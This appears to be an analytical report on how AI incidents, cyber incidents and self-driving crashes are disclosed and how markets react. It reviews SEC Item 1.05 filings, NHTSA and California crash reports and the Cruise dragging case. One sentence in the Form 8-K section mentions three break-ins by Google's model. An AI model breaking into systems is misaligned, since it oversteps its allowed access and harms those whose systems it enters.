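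A better test would compare similar incidents at the same company before and after it added a warning. Many companies added warnings in early 2024, when investors were also becoming more familiar with AI, so the two effects would be hard to separate. Researchers could use companies that had been warning for years, such as Tesla, as a comparison group. If investors' reactions shrank only at the companies with new warnings, disclosure would be a more convincing explanation.

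*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) estimated that AI incidents at five American companies led to an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

Five companies are too few to support a general estimate of a 21% loss. One company could account for most of that figure. If four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85.2%, the average loss would be 21.04%. Even if the losses were less extreme, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

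Ordinary daily price movements are very unlikely to produce an average fall of 21%, so something probably went badly wrong at one or more of these companies. It is harder to show that the AI incidents caused the fall. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow. The incidents may have damaged the companies, or companies already in trouble may have run their AI systems badly while their share prices fell for other reasons.

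Research on cyberattacks gives another reason to doubt that an average loss of 21% is typical. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for common errors in event studies and found that cyber incidents in general had no statistically significant effect on share prices between 2012 and 2022. Data breaches did reduce share prices, by an average of 1.3%. For a 21% loss to be typical, an AI incident would have to reduce share prices by about 16 times as much as a data breach.

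The industry's 0.13% loss is weak evidence of contagion. If the industry's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the average of five events would typically differ from the true value by about 0.45 points, more than three times the reported loss.

### Whether investors already price AI risk

Investors may also react to AI risks before anything goes wrong, by paying less for shares of exposed companies. Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this reaction after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured how well each company managed social risks using ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Over two weeks, shares of companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than those of companies with high scores, after allowing for how much each company might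 gain from AI. The difference was greatest for scores on data privacy and security. Option prices also implied a greater risk of large losses.

This suggests that investors can price AI risks without waiting for companies to disclose them. But the result comes from one event, and any other news in those two weeks that hurt low-scoring companies would have produced the same result.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to track four kinds of news about AI risk over ten years: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation news was reliably linked to stock returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned about 0.5% a month (6–7% a year) more than the least sensitive, which Shen interprets as compensation for risk.

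Even this result probably has little to do with false information. The peaks in misinformation news mostly coincided with political events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were demanding extra returns for uncertainty about AI policy. Her method did not produce a usable measure of news about system failures. Investors might not demand extra returns for the risk of such failures anyway, because they can protect themselves against an accident at one company by owning shares in many.

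Wang and Yen found in *Does AI bring value to firms?* that AI risk factors in annual reports help explain companies' market values, and they suggest that investors reward companies for being aware of the risks. But companies that invest heavily in AI may also have more risks to disclose, in which case investors may be valuing the AI rather than the disclosure.

### Reporting incidents on Form 8-K

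Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyber incidents. They would also add a permanent section on AI to the annual report and have the SEC explain which AI matters are material. With the new 8-K item, investors would learn about a specific incident soon after it happened, and researchers would have a date around which to measure abnormal returns. Of the 1,901 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies reported only 27 in these forms.

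The SEC has so far declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on the general materiality standard. Its Investor Advisory Committee has called AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", according to Saeri and colleagues.

One objection is that the proposal might add little, because it would cover only material incidents. Investors can already learn about incidents with large financial effects, as they did when Zillow reported its losses on a Form 8-K. Alphabet could probably have left out the three break-ins by Google's model, since Google said they had done no harm. The new item would be most useful for incidents whose cost is still uncertain, because companies can currently wait for a lawsuit or a loss before disclosing them.

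Removing the materiality test would instead produce too many reports. Alphabet was involved in 86 of the incidents from 2019 to July 2026 that Chincholikar and Chawla studied, so it would have filed about one report a month. Many would have described minor errors, and investors might have stopped reading the reports.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an incident and who reports it. A data breach usually involves a company's own systems and a countable number of victims. But when a chatbot spreads a false rumour, one company may have built the model, another may run the chatbot, and a third may own the platform where the rumour spreads. Each could argue that another company should file the report.

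OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to file while they remain private. Strauss and colleagues therefore want to reverse the parts of the 2012 JOBS Act that let large private companies avoid public reporting. This would require the most important AI developers to file, but it would also impose the full costs of public reporting on many companies unrelated to AI.

Form 8-K would still leave out harm that costs a company nothing, unless Congress or the SEC also adopted double materiality. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could instead make such harm expensive for the company. The EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited AI practices, and the British regulator Ofcom can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Existing rules would require a company that expected a fine of that size to tell its investors. But authorities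 can fine a company only for harm that a law forbids, and it is unclear what law Google would have broken by changing how it ranks Turkish news.

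## The US rule on disclosing cyber incidents to investors

Strauss and colleagues model their proposed AI filing on a rule for cyber incidents that took effect on 18 December 2023. A listed American company that suffers a material cyber incident must report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. These reports are public and dated, so researchers can check whether share prices react to them. Their results conflict, partly because companies have filed so few reports.

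### How the rule works

A company has four business days to file, starting when it decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but a later decision still means a later deadline. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, found that the median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident. The average was 7.9 days.

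The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely impact on the company. If the company does not yet know some of this information, it must add it in an amendment within four business days of finding out. The SEC expects companies to consider damage to their reputation and the risk of lawsuits as well as direct financial losses.

A company may delay its report only if the US attorney general requests the delay in writing to protect national security or public safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). A company that only needs more time to repair its systems does not qualify. AT&T received two delays in 2024 before it disclosed that hackers had stolen the call and text records of nearly all its customers.

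### What happens to share prices

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers Item 1.05 reports. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) and *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) cover news of cyberattacks from before the rule existed.

| Study | Events | Window | Average result |
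|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 54 reports under Item 1.05 | From the day before the report to five trading days after it | −3.07% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 attacks, 2012–2022 | Three days | −0.30% |
| Celeny and colleagues | 167 incidents, 2012–2022 | Three days | −0.74% to −0.89% |

Block's figure is a price change that isn't adjusted for movements in the market. Those movements make the estimate noisier but are unlikely to explain an average fall of 3%, because the reports are spread over nearly two years and the market typically rises by only a fraction of 1% in six trading days.

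A bigger problem is that Block treats every report as a separate incident, though some were probably updates on the same attack. The 54 reports came from only 36 companies, three of which filed three reports each. If the study had 36 independent observations with the same average and spread, chance alone would produce a fall this large about 3% of the time, instead of the 1% Block calculates.

Block also found that companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. However, the study grouped companies by their value when Block collected the data, which could be long after the report. A company whose shares collapsed after an attack was more likely to be worth less than $2 billion by then, so this method puts some of the worst results in the small group.

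Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also report losses in dollars, which are much more striking at $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. They calculated these figures by multiplying the average percentage loss by the companies' average market value, $206 billion. This gives the true average loss only if the percentage loss is unrelated to company size. Suppose a company worth $400 billion loses nothing and one worth $12 billion loses 0.30%. The average percentage loss is 0.15% and the average value is $206 billion, so the method gives $309 million, but the true average loss is $18 million.

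In the same study, companies lost 0.79% over three days after their first attack but 0.14% after later ones. First attacks may surprise investors more, but the difference could also be due to chance. Over 21 days, the average loss was 0.19%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Why a significant result can disappear

Celeny and colleagues found a larger average loss than Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali did, but concluded that it might be due to chance. Researchers judge this by dividing the average by its standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. The result is called a t-statistic. By convention, a finding is statistically significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2.

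As MacKinlay warned, events that cluster in time are not independent, but the simplest formula for the standard error assumes that they are. If five retailers report breaches in a week when poor sales figures drag down all retail shares, each breach will seem to have lowered its company's share price.

If the unexplained returns of n companies have an average correlation of r, the correction multiplies the standard error by

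√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

The main calculation by Celeny and colleagues covers 126 of the incidents and 48 companies, with an average correlation of 0.012 between pairs of companies. Even this small correlation raises the standard error by a factor of √(1 + 47 × 0.012) ≈ 1.25, because it applies to every pair. The t-statistic goes from −2.6 to −2.1, which is still significant.

A second correction, to the standard error, makes more difference. Share prices vary more than usual around a cyber incident, so one based on ordinary days is too small. With both corrections, the t-statistic is only −1.2.

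The correction for clustering may be too strict, because it suits events that happen at the same time. These 126 incidents were spread over almost nine years, so relatively few of their three-day windows would have overlapped. Without the correction, the t-statistic would be about −1.5, which is still not significant. The result therefore loses significance mainly because of the extra volatility.

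Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali seem to have made neither correction. Their three-day result has a t-statistic of −2.2, so a standard error only 15% larger would make it insignificant.

Cyber incidents may still harm share prices. With both corrections, the data from Celeny and colleagues are compatible with anything from an average loss of about 2% to a small gain. The clearer 1.3% loss after data breaches is also uncertain, because they tested ten types of incident. With ten independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

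The larger fall in Block's study may be real, because Item 1.05 is meant for serious incidents, while news databases also include minor ones. But a price fall after a report reflects the damage from the attack as well as the effect of disclosing it. Isolating the rule's effect would require comparing similar attacks before and after December 2023, or at companies with and without a duty to report, which none of these studies does.

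### From mandatory to voluntary reports

In the first months of the rule, companies often used Item 1.05 for incidents that had done them little harm. According to Greenberg Traurig, they may have feared that the SEC would question a decision not to report. On 21 May 2024, the head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance published a statement asking companies to use a different heading, such as Item 8.01, for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. Item 8.01 is voluntary and covers any event a company thinks investors should know about.

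Companies quickly followed this advice, as Debevoise's counts show.

| Companies reporting | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 | Share using Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 | 24% |

The number of companies reporting incidents stayed at about five a month, so the statement mostly changed which heading they used. Greenberg Traurig counted 15 companies under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01 from April 2024 to early 2025. Debevoise later counted 29 under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 from the start of the rule to May 2026, with five companies in both groups, according to a summary on compliancehub.wiki. These later totals are approximate, because Block had found 36 companies under Item 1.05 six months earlier, more than Debevoise's 29.

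The change made a report under Item 1.05 a stronger sign to investors that an incident is serious. Of the 17 companies that used the item before the statement, 2 identified a material impact in their first report, compared with 5 of the 9 that used it afterwards.

Reports under Item 8.01 are harder to interpret, because a company may use the heading when it has concluded that an incident is immaterial or when it has not decided. Levi Strauss used it in August 2026 after an intruder gained access to three employees' computers, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*. Item 8.01 sets no deadline or required contents for cyber incidents, and the reports are usually much shorter. A company may prefer to leave materiality undecided, because the four-day deadline does not start until it decides that the incident is material.

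Investors are probably better informed overall than they were in early 2024, when serious and trivial incidents appeared under the same heading. They would learn even more if companies that report an incident voluntarily had to say whether they had finished assessing it.

### What a breach does to rivals

A breach can cause both contagion and a competitive effect. Contagion is most likely when companies share the same weakness, as in 2020, when attackers reached many organisations by tampering with software from a single supplier, SolarWinds.

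Some indirect evidence supports a competitive effect. Celeny and colleagues cite research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. Some of this business presumably went to rivals, but that does not show that the rivals' share prices rose.

The evidence for contagion is also indirect. Andreadis and others studied the interest rates American local governments pay on new bonds. When the number of cyberattacks reported in the news rose by 1% in a county, these rates rose by 0.037 to 0.059 percentage points. Lenders may have become more worried about every borrower in the area, but some of those borrowers may have been attacked themselves.

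Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied a different kind of spillover. In June 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed a breach that affected 22.1 million records. Companies attacked before the disclosure lost 0.01% on average over three days, while those attacked afterwards lost 0.33%. The study suggests that the government's breach made investors more alert. But only 81 of the 776 attacks came before the disclosure, so the standard error for that group is about 0.4 percentage points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

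The effect on rivals' share prices would be hard to measure directly because even the effect on victims is small. Suppose a breach moves the share prices of a group of rivals by a fifth of the 0.30% that the victim's shares lose, and the group's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A researcher would then need about 2,200 breaches to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

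### Attackers who threaten to report their victims

Criminals tried to use the rule before it took effect. In November 2023 a ransomware group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not reported the group's own attack within four days. The rule did not apply until December, so MeridianLink had not missed a deadline, but the publicity put more pressure on it to pay.

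This threat works best against a company that has not disclosed an incident that might be material. A company that has already reported the attack has little to fear from a complaint and less reason to pay for secrecy. The rule could therefore make extortion harder in some cases and easier in others. It is hard to tell which is more common because victims rarely discuss ransom payments. None of the 26 companies in Debevoise's review disclosed a payment.

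Reports could also help attackers by describing a company's defences. To reduce this risk, the SEC focused Item 1.05 on an incident's impact when it adopted the rule, and let companies omit technical details that would hamper their response. Criminals can still threaten to complain to the SEC, and a company's best protection is to report on time.

Banks and securities firms still object to a companion rule, Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five of their trade associations warn that these descriptions give attackers a "roadmap", for instance by identifying officers a criminal could impersonate. The SEC had already removed some of the most detailed requirements in response to such warnings. The associations also complain that the descriptions have become so similar that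 investors learn little from them. If so, most of the descriptions can't help attackers much either, though the names of particular officers might.

### Early reports with little in them

A company that reports within days often knows little about what happened. The clothing company V.F. Corporation reported in December 2023 that it did not yet know the full scope, nature or impact of its cyber incident. The SEC's staff asked for more information, and V.F. filed an amendment in January that described the incident in more detail but identified no further material impact.

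Debevoise's figures suggest that this was common. Twenty of the 26 companies reported that someone had accessed or stolen data, but only six described the data in their first report, and nine did so in an amendment. One company blamed a foreign state and later corrected this to a criminal group. Investors who read only the first reports would have missed much of the important information.

The SEC says a company should report a clearly serious incident even if it cannot yet measure the impact, and add the details later. Between May and July 2024, its staff sent 14 letters that questioned the heading companies had filed under or asked them to say more about the impact. In AT&T's case, the staff rejected the argument that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe.

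Amendments are a reasonable solution, but investors cannot easily check whether companies file them within the four-day deadline because, as Greenberg Traurig notes, companies do not say when they learned the new information. Most amendments report that operations have resumed and that the company has found no material impact.

A first report can also mislead when the company knows more than it discloses. In January 2021, before the rule existed, Flagstar Bancorp told investors that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had stolen names and Social Security numbers. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in 2024 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report, according to compliancehub.wiki.

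### Whether the rule will survive

The rule was still in force in late November 2026, but the SEC may weaken or repeal it. The five trade associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to abolish Item 1.05 and repeated the request in April 2026. They argue that companies already have to disclose material information under general rules and can use Item 8.01 for cyber incidents. They also note that SEC chair Paul Atkins declined to create special disclosure rules for AI, and they want him to treat cyber risks the same way.

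Atkins wants companies to disclose less information that is immaterial, and the SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The SEC has also proposed letting companies publish financial reports twice a year instead of quarterly. If it adopts this change, investors may wait longer to learn about an incident from a regular report, which would make prompt reports on Form 8-K more valuable.

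The trade associations would prefer companies to share sensitive details confidentially with regulators. A separate rule will require many companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The rule was under White House review on 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). These reports could help the government warn other potential victims, but if the SEC also abolished Item 1.05, investors would depend more on what companies chose to tell them.

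## Crash reporting for driver assistance and self-driving cars

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report certain crashes of cars that drive themselves or help a person drive. This requirement is the closest existing equivalent to mandatory public incident reports about AI. Unlike the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, it applies whether or not investors would care about a crash, and the regulator publishes the reports with the company's name.

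### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, created the duty to report crashes in June 2021 with its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order covers both driver assistance and self-driving systems. Driver assistance, which the industry calls Level 2, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, as Tesla's Autopilot does. A self-driving system, such as the one in Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

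A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets these requirements:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Self-driving | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | 5 days |
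| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Report | 5 days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report if it probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the car hit something | 15th of the next month |

The deadlines start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper or a customer, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can owe up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

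NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details. Companies can ask it to withhold only three things: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These are the details readers most need to judge the technology. Tesla withheld the descriptions of four crashes its Cybercab robotaxi had during testing in September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) points out that the public data don't show who was at fault.

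### The 2025 amendment

In late 2024, President-elect Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the order because it required "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Tesla also disliked the order and thought the data could mislead consumers. NHTSA kept the order but reduced its requirements from June 2025. The law firm Sidley notes in its summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, that the order's basic structure did not change.

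A very short reporting deadline helps little if the regulator isn't ready to act on the reports. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its staff often took several days to follow up, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway.

The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to confirm that they had no crashes in a given month, which makes a failure to file harder to spot. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* supported keeping the order but criticized the new version for doing little about underreporting.

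The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA has planned for some time to replace it with a permanent regulation, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and still planned to in May 2026. That month it rejected requests to collect data on near misses and mileage. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of self-driving cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

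### California's reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) separately requires companies that test self-driving cars to report any collision that causes damage or injury within ten days of the collision. Each year, the companies must also report the miles they drove and list their disengagements, which are the occasions when the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety.

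Disengagement reports include the mileage that the federal reports lack, but they measure safety poorly. A company can lower its disengagement rate by testing on easy roads. It can also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), reported only nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with test drivers in 2022, but the DMV suspended its driverless permits the following year. Tesla mostly avoided filing these reports because it classified its system as driver assistance.

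### The first federal figures

NHTSA published its first data on 15 June 2022. Over about ten months, carmakers had reported 392 driver-assistance crashes, in which six people died. Tesla accounted for 273 of the crashes, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10. Companies had also reported 130 crashes of self-driving vehicles, including 62 from Waymo.

Newspapers focused on Tesla's 70% share, although NHTSA's head, Steven Cliff, had warned against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone. Companies did not have to report how many miles people had driven with the systems on. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that researchers cannot calculate or compare crash rates without that information.

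The companies also differed in how they learned about crashes. Teslas send data to the company automatically, while Honda said it relied on unverified statements from customers. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer with better data connections may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them.

These objections do not show that Teslas were safe. About 830,000 Teslas had driver assistance at the time, compared with roughly 6 million Hondas. Adjusting for the number of cars makes Tesla look worse, with 33 reported crashes per 100,000 cars compared with Honda's 1.5. Adjusting for how often people used the systems, and for crashes Honda never heard about, would make Tesla look better, but nobody outside the companies could tell by how much.

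### More crashes but a lower crash rate

Suppose two companies sell driver assistance. Company A's cars report every crash automatically, while Company B hears about only half of its crashes.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 300 | 60 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 30 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Actual crashes | 300 | 120 |
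| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 4.0 |

In this example, Company A reports five times as many crashes as Company B, but its true crash rate is less than half of Company B's. Adjusting for mileage alone would rank the companies correctly but still hide most of the difference in safety.

Within one company, too, the city with more crashes can have the lower crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco and 74 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo drove an estimated 36.37 million miles in San Francisco and 7.29 million in Austin, so it had 7.0 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 10.2 in Austin.

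Even this comparison is uncertain, because the paper estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of Waymo's all-time mileage across the four cities studied. Austin was a new market, so its share of recent driving was probably larger than the 6.3% the paper assumed. If that share was 9%, Austin's rate would be 7.1, almost the same as San Francisco's.

The number of reported incidents can also rise while driving becomes safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven grew by a factor of 3.3. The number of incidents would therefore have almost doubled. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports a decline over a longer period for Waymo, from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer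 than six in 2026.

Some of that improvement comes from the 2025 amendment, after which companies no longer had to report many minor crashes. A fairer comparison would use only crashes that companies had to report both before and after the change, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

Some headlines still report raw crash counts. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covered the first two months of Tesla's service. Four of the crashes have public descriptions. The car drove into a pothole in one, drove over a kerb in another, and was stationary when another vehicle hit it in the other two. Other journalists now report crash rates, as Archer (2026) did in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*.

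### Who acted on the reports

The clearest effect of the reports has been on NHTSA. By late 2024 it had used them in investigations of crashes involving six companies, according to Engadget. In October 2024, for example, it opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in fog, dust or sun glare, one of them fatal. It could do this without mileage data because several similar crashes can point to a defect however many miles the cars have driven.

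NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that the reports are useful for monitoring incidents but not for comparing the safety of different systems.

The reports' role in recalls is less clear. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. In August 2021, NHTSA had opened the investigation that led to the recall because of 11 crashes with emergency vehicles, most of which happened before it issued the order. Later reports gave investigators many more crashes to examine, but they might have reached the same conclusion without the reports.

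The order also does not capture dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, and that the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA now plans standards and tests for how self-driving cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget lists a related rulemaking that would identify ways to predict and track safety outcomes. NHTSA learns about problems from complaints and the press as well as from crash reports, so we cannot attribute these plans entirely to the order.

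Investors showed no obvious reaction to the first data. Tesla's shares rose by 5.5% on the day of publication and fell by 8.5% the next day, while the S&P 500 rose by 1.5% and then fell by 3.3% after a large increase in interest rates. Assuming Tesla's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, their cumulative abnormal return over the two days was about +0.6%, which is tiny for such a volatile share. One event cannot rule out a modest effect. Investors already knew that NHTSA was investigating Autopilot, and Tesla was warning them in its filings about fatal accidents.

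In annual surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55% in January 2022 to 68% in January 2023. The 13-point increase is too large to be chance, but other news about Tesla and robotaxis during that year could also have caused it. AAA did not ask respondents whether they had heard about NHTSA's crash figures.

### What Cruise left out

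On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it in those meetings. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video without describing what happened at the end, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part clearly. The law firm blamed poor judgement and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise meant to deceive them.

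Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and its chief executive resigned.

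| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| Justice Department | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report | November 2024 |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

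Cruise might not have survived even if it had given a full account of the crash, because the DMV could have suspended its permits for safety reasons alone and GM was already losing large sums on the business. But a full account would have removed the accusation of misrepresentation and the grounds for the criminal case. It would also have shown that a human driver caused the first collision, which was in Cruise's favour.

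The case shows how much depends on the description in an incident report. Cruise met its duty to report that a crash had happened, but readers of its first report would have learned only that the car had hit a pedestrian thrown in front of it, whom a careful human driver might also have failed to avoid. The omitted details showed that the car did not recognise that a person was underneath it. Regulators discovered this within weeks because they had other sources, which they may not have for an incident inside an AI developer's own computer systems.

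The suspension's effect on investors is impossible to isolate. On the same day, GM published its quarterly results, withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and lost production at another factory to the strike.

### Waymo after the Cruise crash

California's regulators treated the case mainly as a problem with Cruise. They left Waymo's permits in place, and in March 2024 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. Some former Cruise passengers in San Francisco probably switched to Waymo, which would be a competitive effect, but Waymo was also expanding in other cities.

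AAA's surveys found no sign of contagion either. The share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 66% in January 2024, three months after the crash, to 61% a year later. The crash may still have slowed the decline. Experiments can test more directly whether people blame one company's AI for another's failure.

Anyone who combined the public records had a reason to distinguish between Waymo and Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) matched NHTSA's crash reports with the mileage the companies reported to the Public Utilities Commission for March 2022 to July 2023. Per mile driven in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber's human drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The study came out too late to influence the DMV's suspension decision, but its data were from before the crash.

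New rules have affected the whole industry, though it is unclear how much Cruise contributed to them. A 2024 California law lets police issue notices to companies when their driverless cars break traffic laws. Officials were already complaining about robotaxis blocking fire engines before the Cruise crash. Many recent worries are about Waymo because it now operates the most robotaxis. The Los Angeles Times reports that San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask the state for control over when and how companies deploy robotaxis.

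### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with human drivers'. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. In September 2026 the company put the reduction at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

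Waymo's employees wrote these studies, and the results depend heavily on the estimate of how often human drivers would crash. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo reported no crashes with serious injuries in 67 million miles and estimated that human drivers would have had 11. If Waymo's cars crashed at that rate, the chance of having no such crashes would be about 1 in 60,000. Luck can't plausibly explain the result, so critics have to question whether 11 is the right estimate for the streets and conditions in which Waymo drives.

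The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, made its own comparison using 736 reports of self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Human drivers don't report half of their crashes to the police, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The IIHS therefore estimated how many of the 736 crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and arrived at 22%.

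On the IIHS's comparable measure, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. That is 68% lower than the IIHS's figure for human drivers, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. A reader who instead compared the human figure with the 5.4 self-driving incidents per million miles reported in 2025 would conclude that self-driving cars were more dangerous.

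Classification errors are unlikely to overturn this result, because at the human rate Waymo would have had 203 such crashes, more than three times as many as the IIHS counted. But Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, though it had driven too little there for a reliable estimate.

The difference in driving conditions is a stronger objection. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also did not use highways during the study. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo could be safer than average without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

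Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 2.4 deaths in the 200 million miles that Waymo had driven by February 2026. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which Waymo appeared to have caused. With so few crashes, the comparison depends mostly on whether one counts those that were someone else's fault.

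The IIHS also identified 50 comparable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because they had not supplied their mileage. According to the unravelling argument, readers will suspect the companies that stay silent, but a small company may also stay silent to hide how little it has driven.

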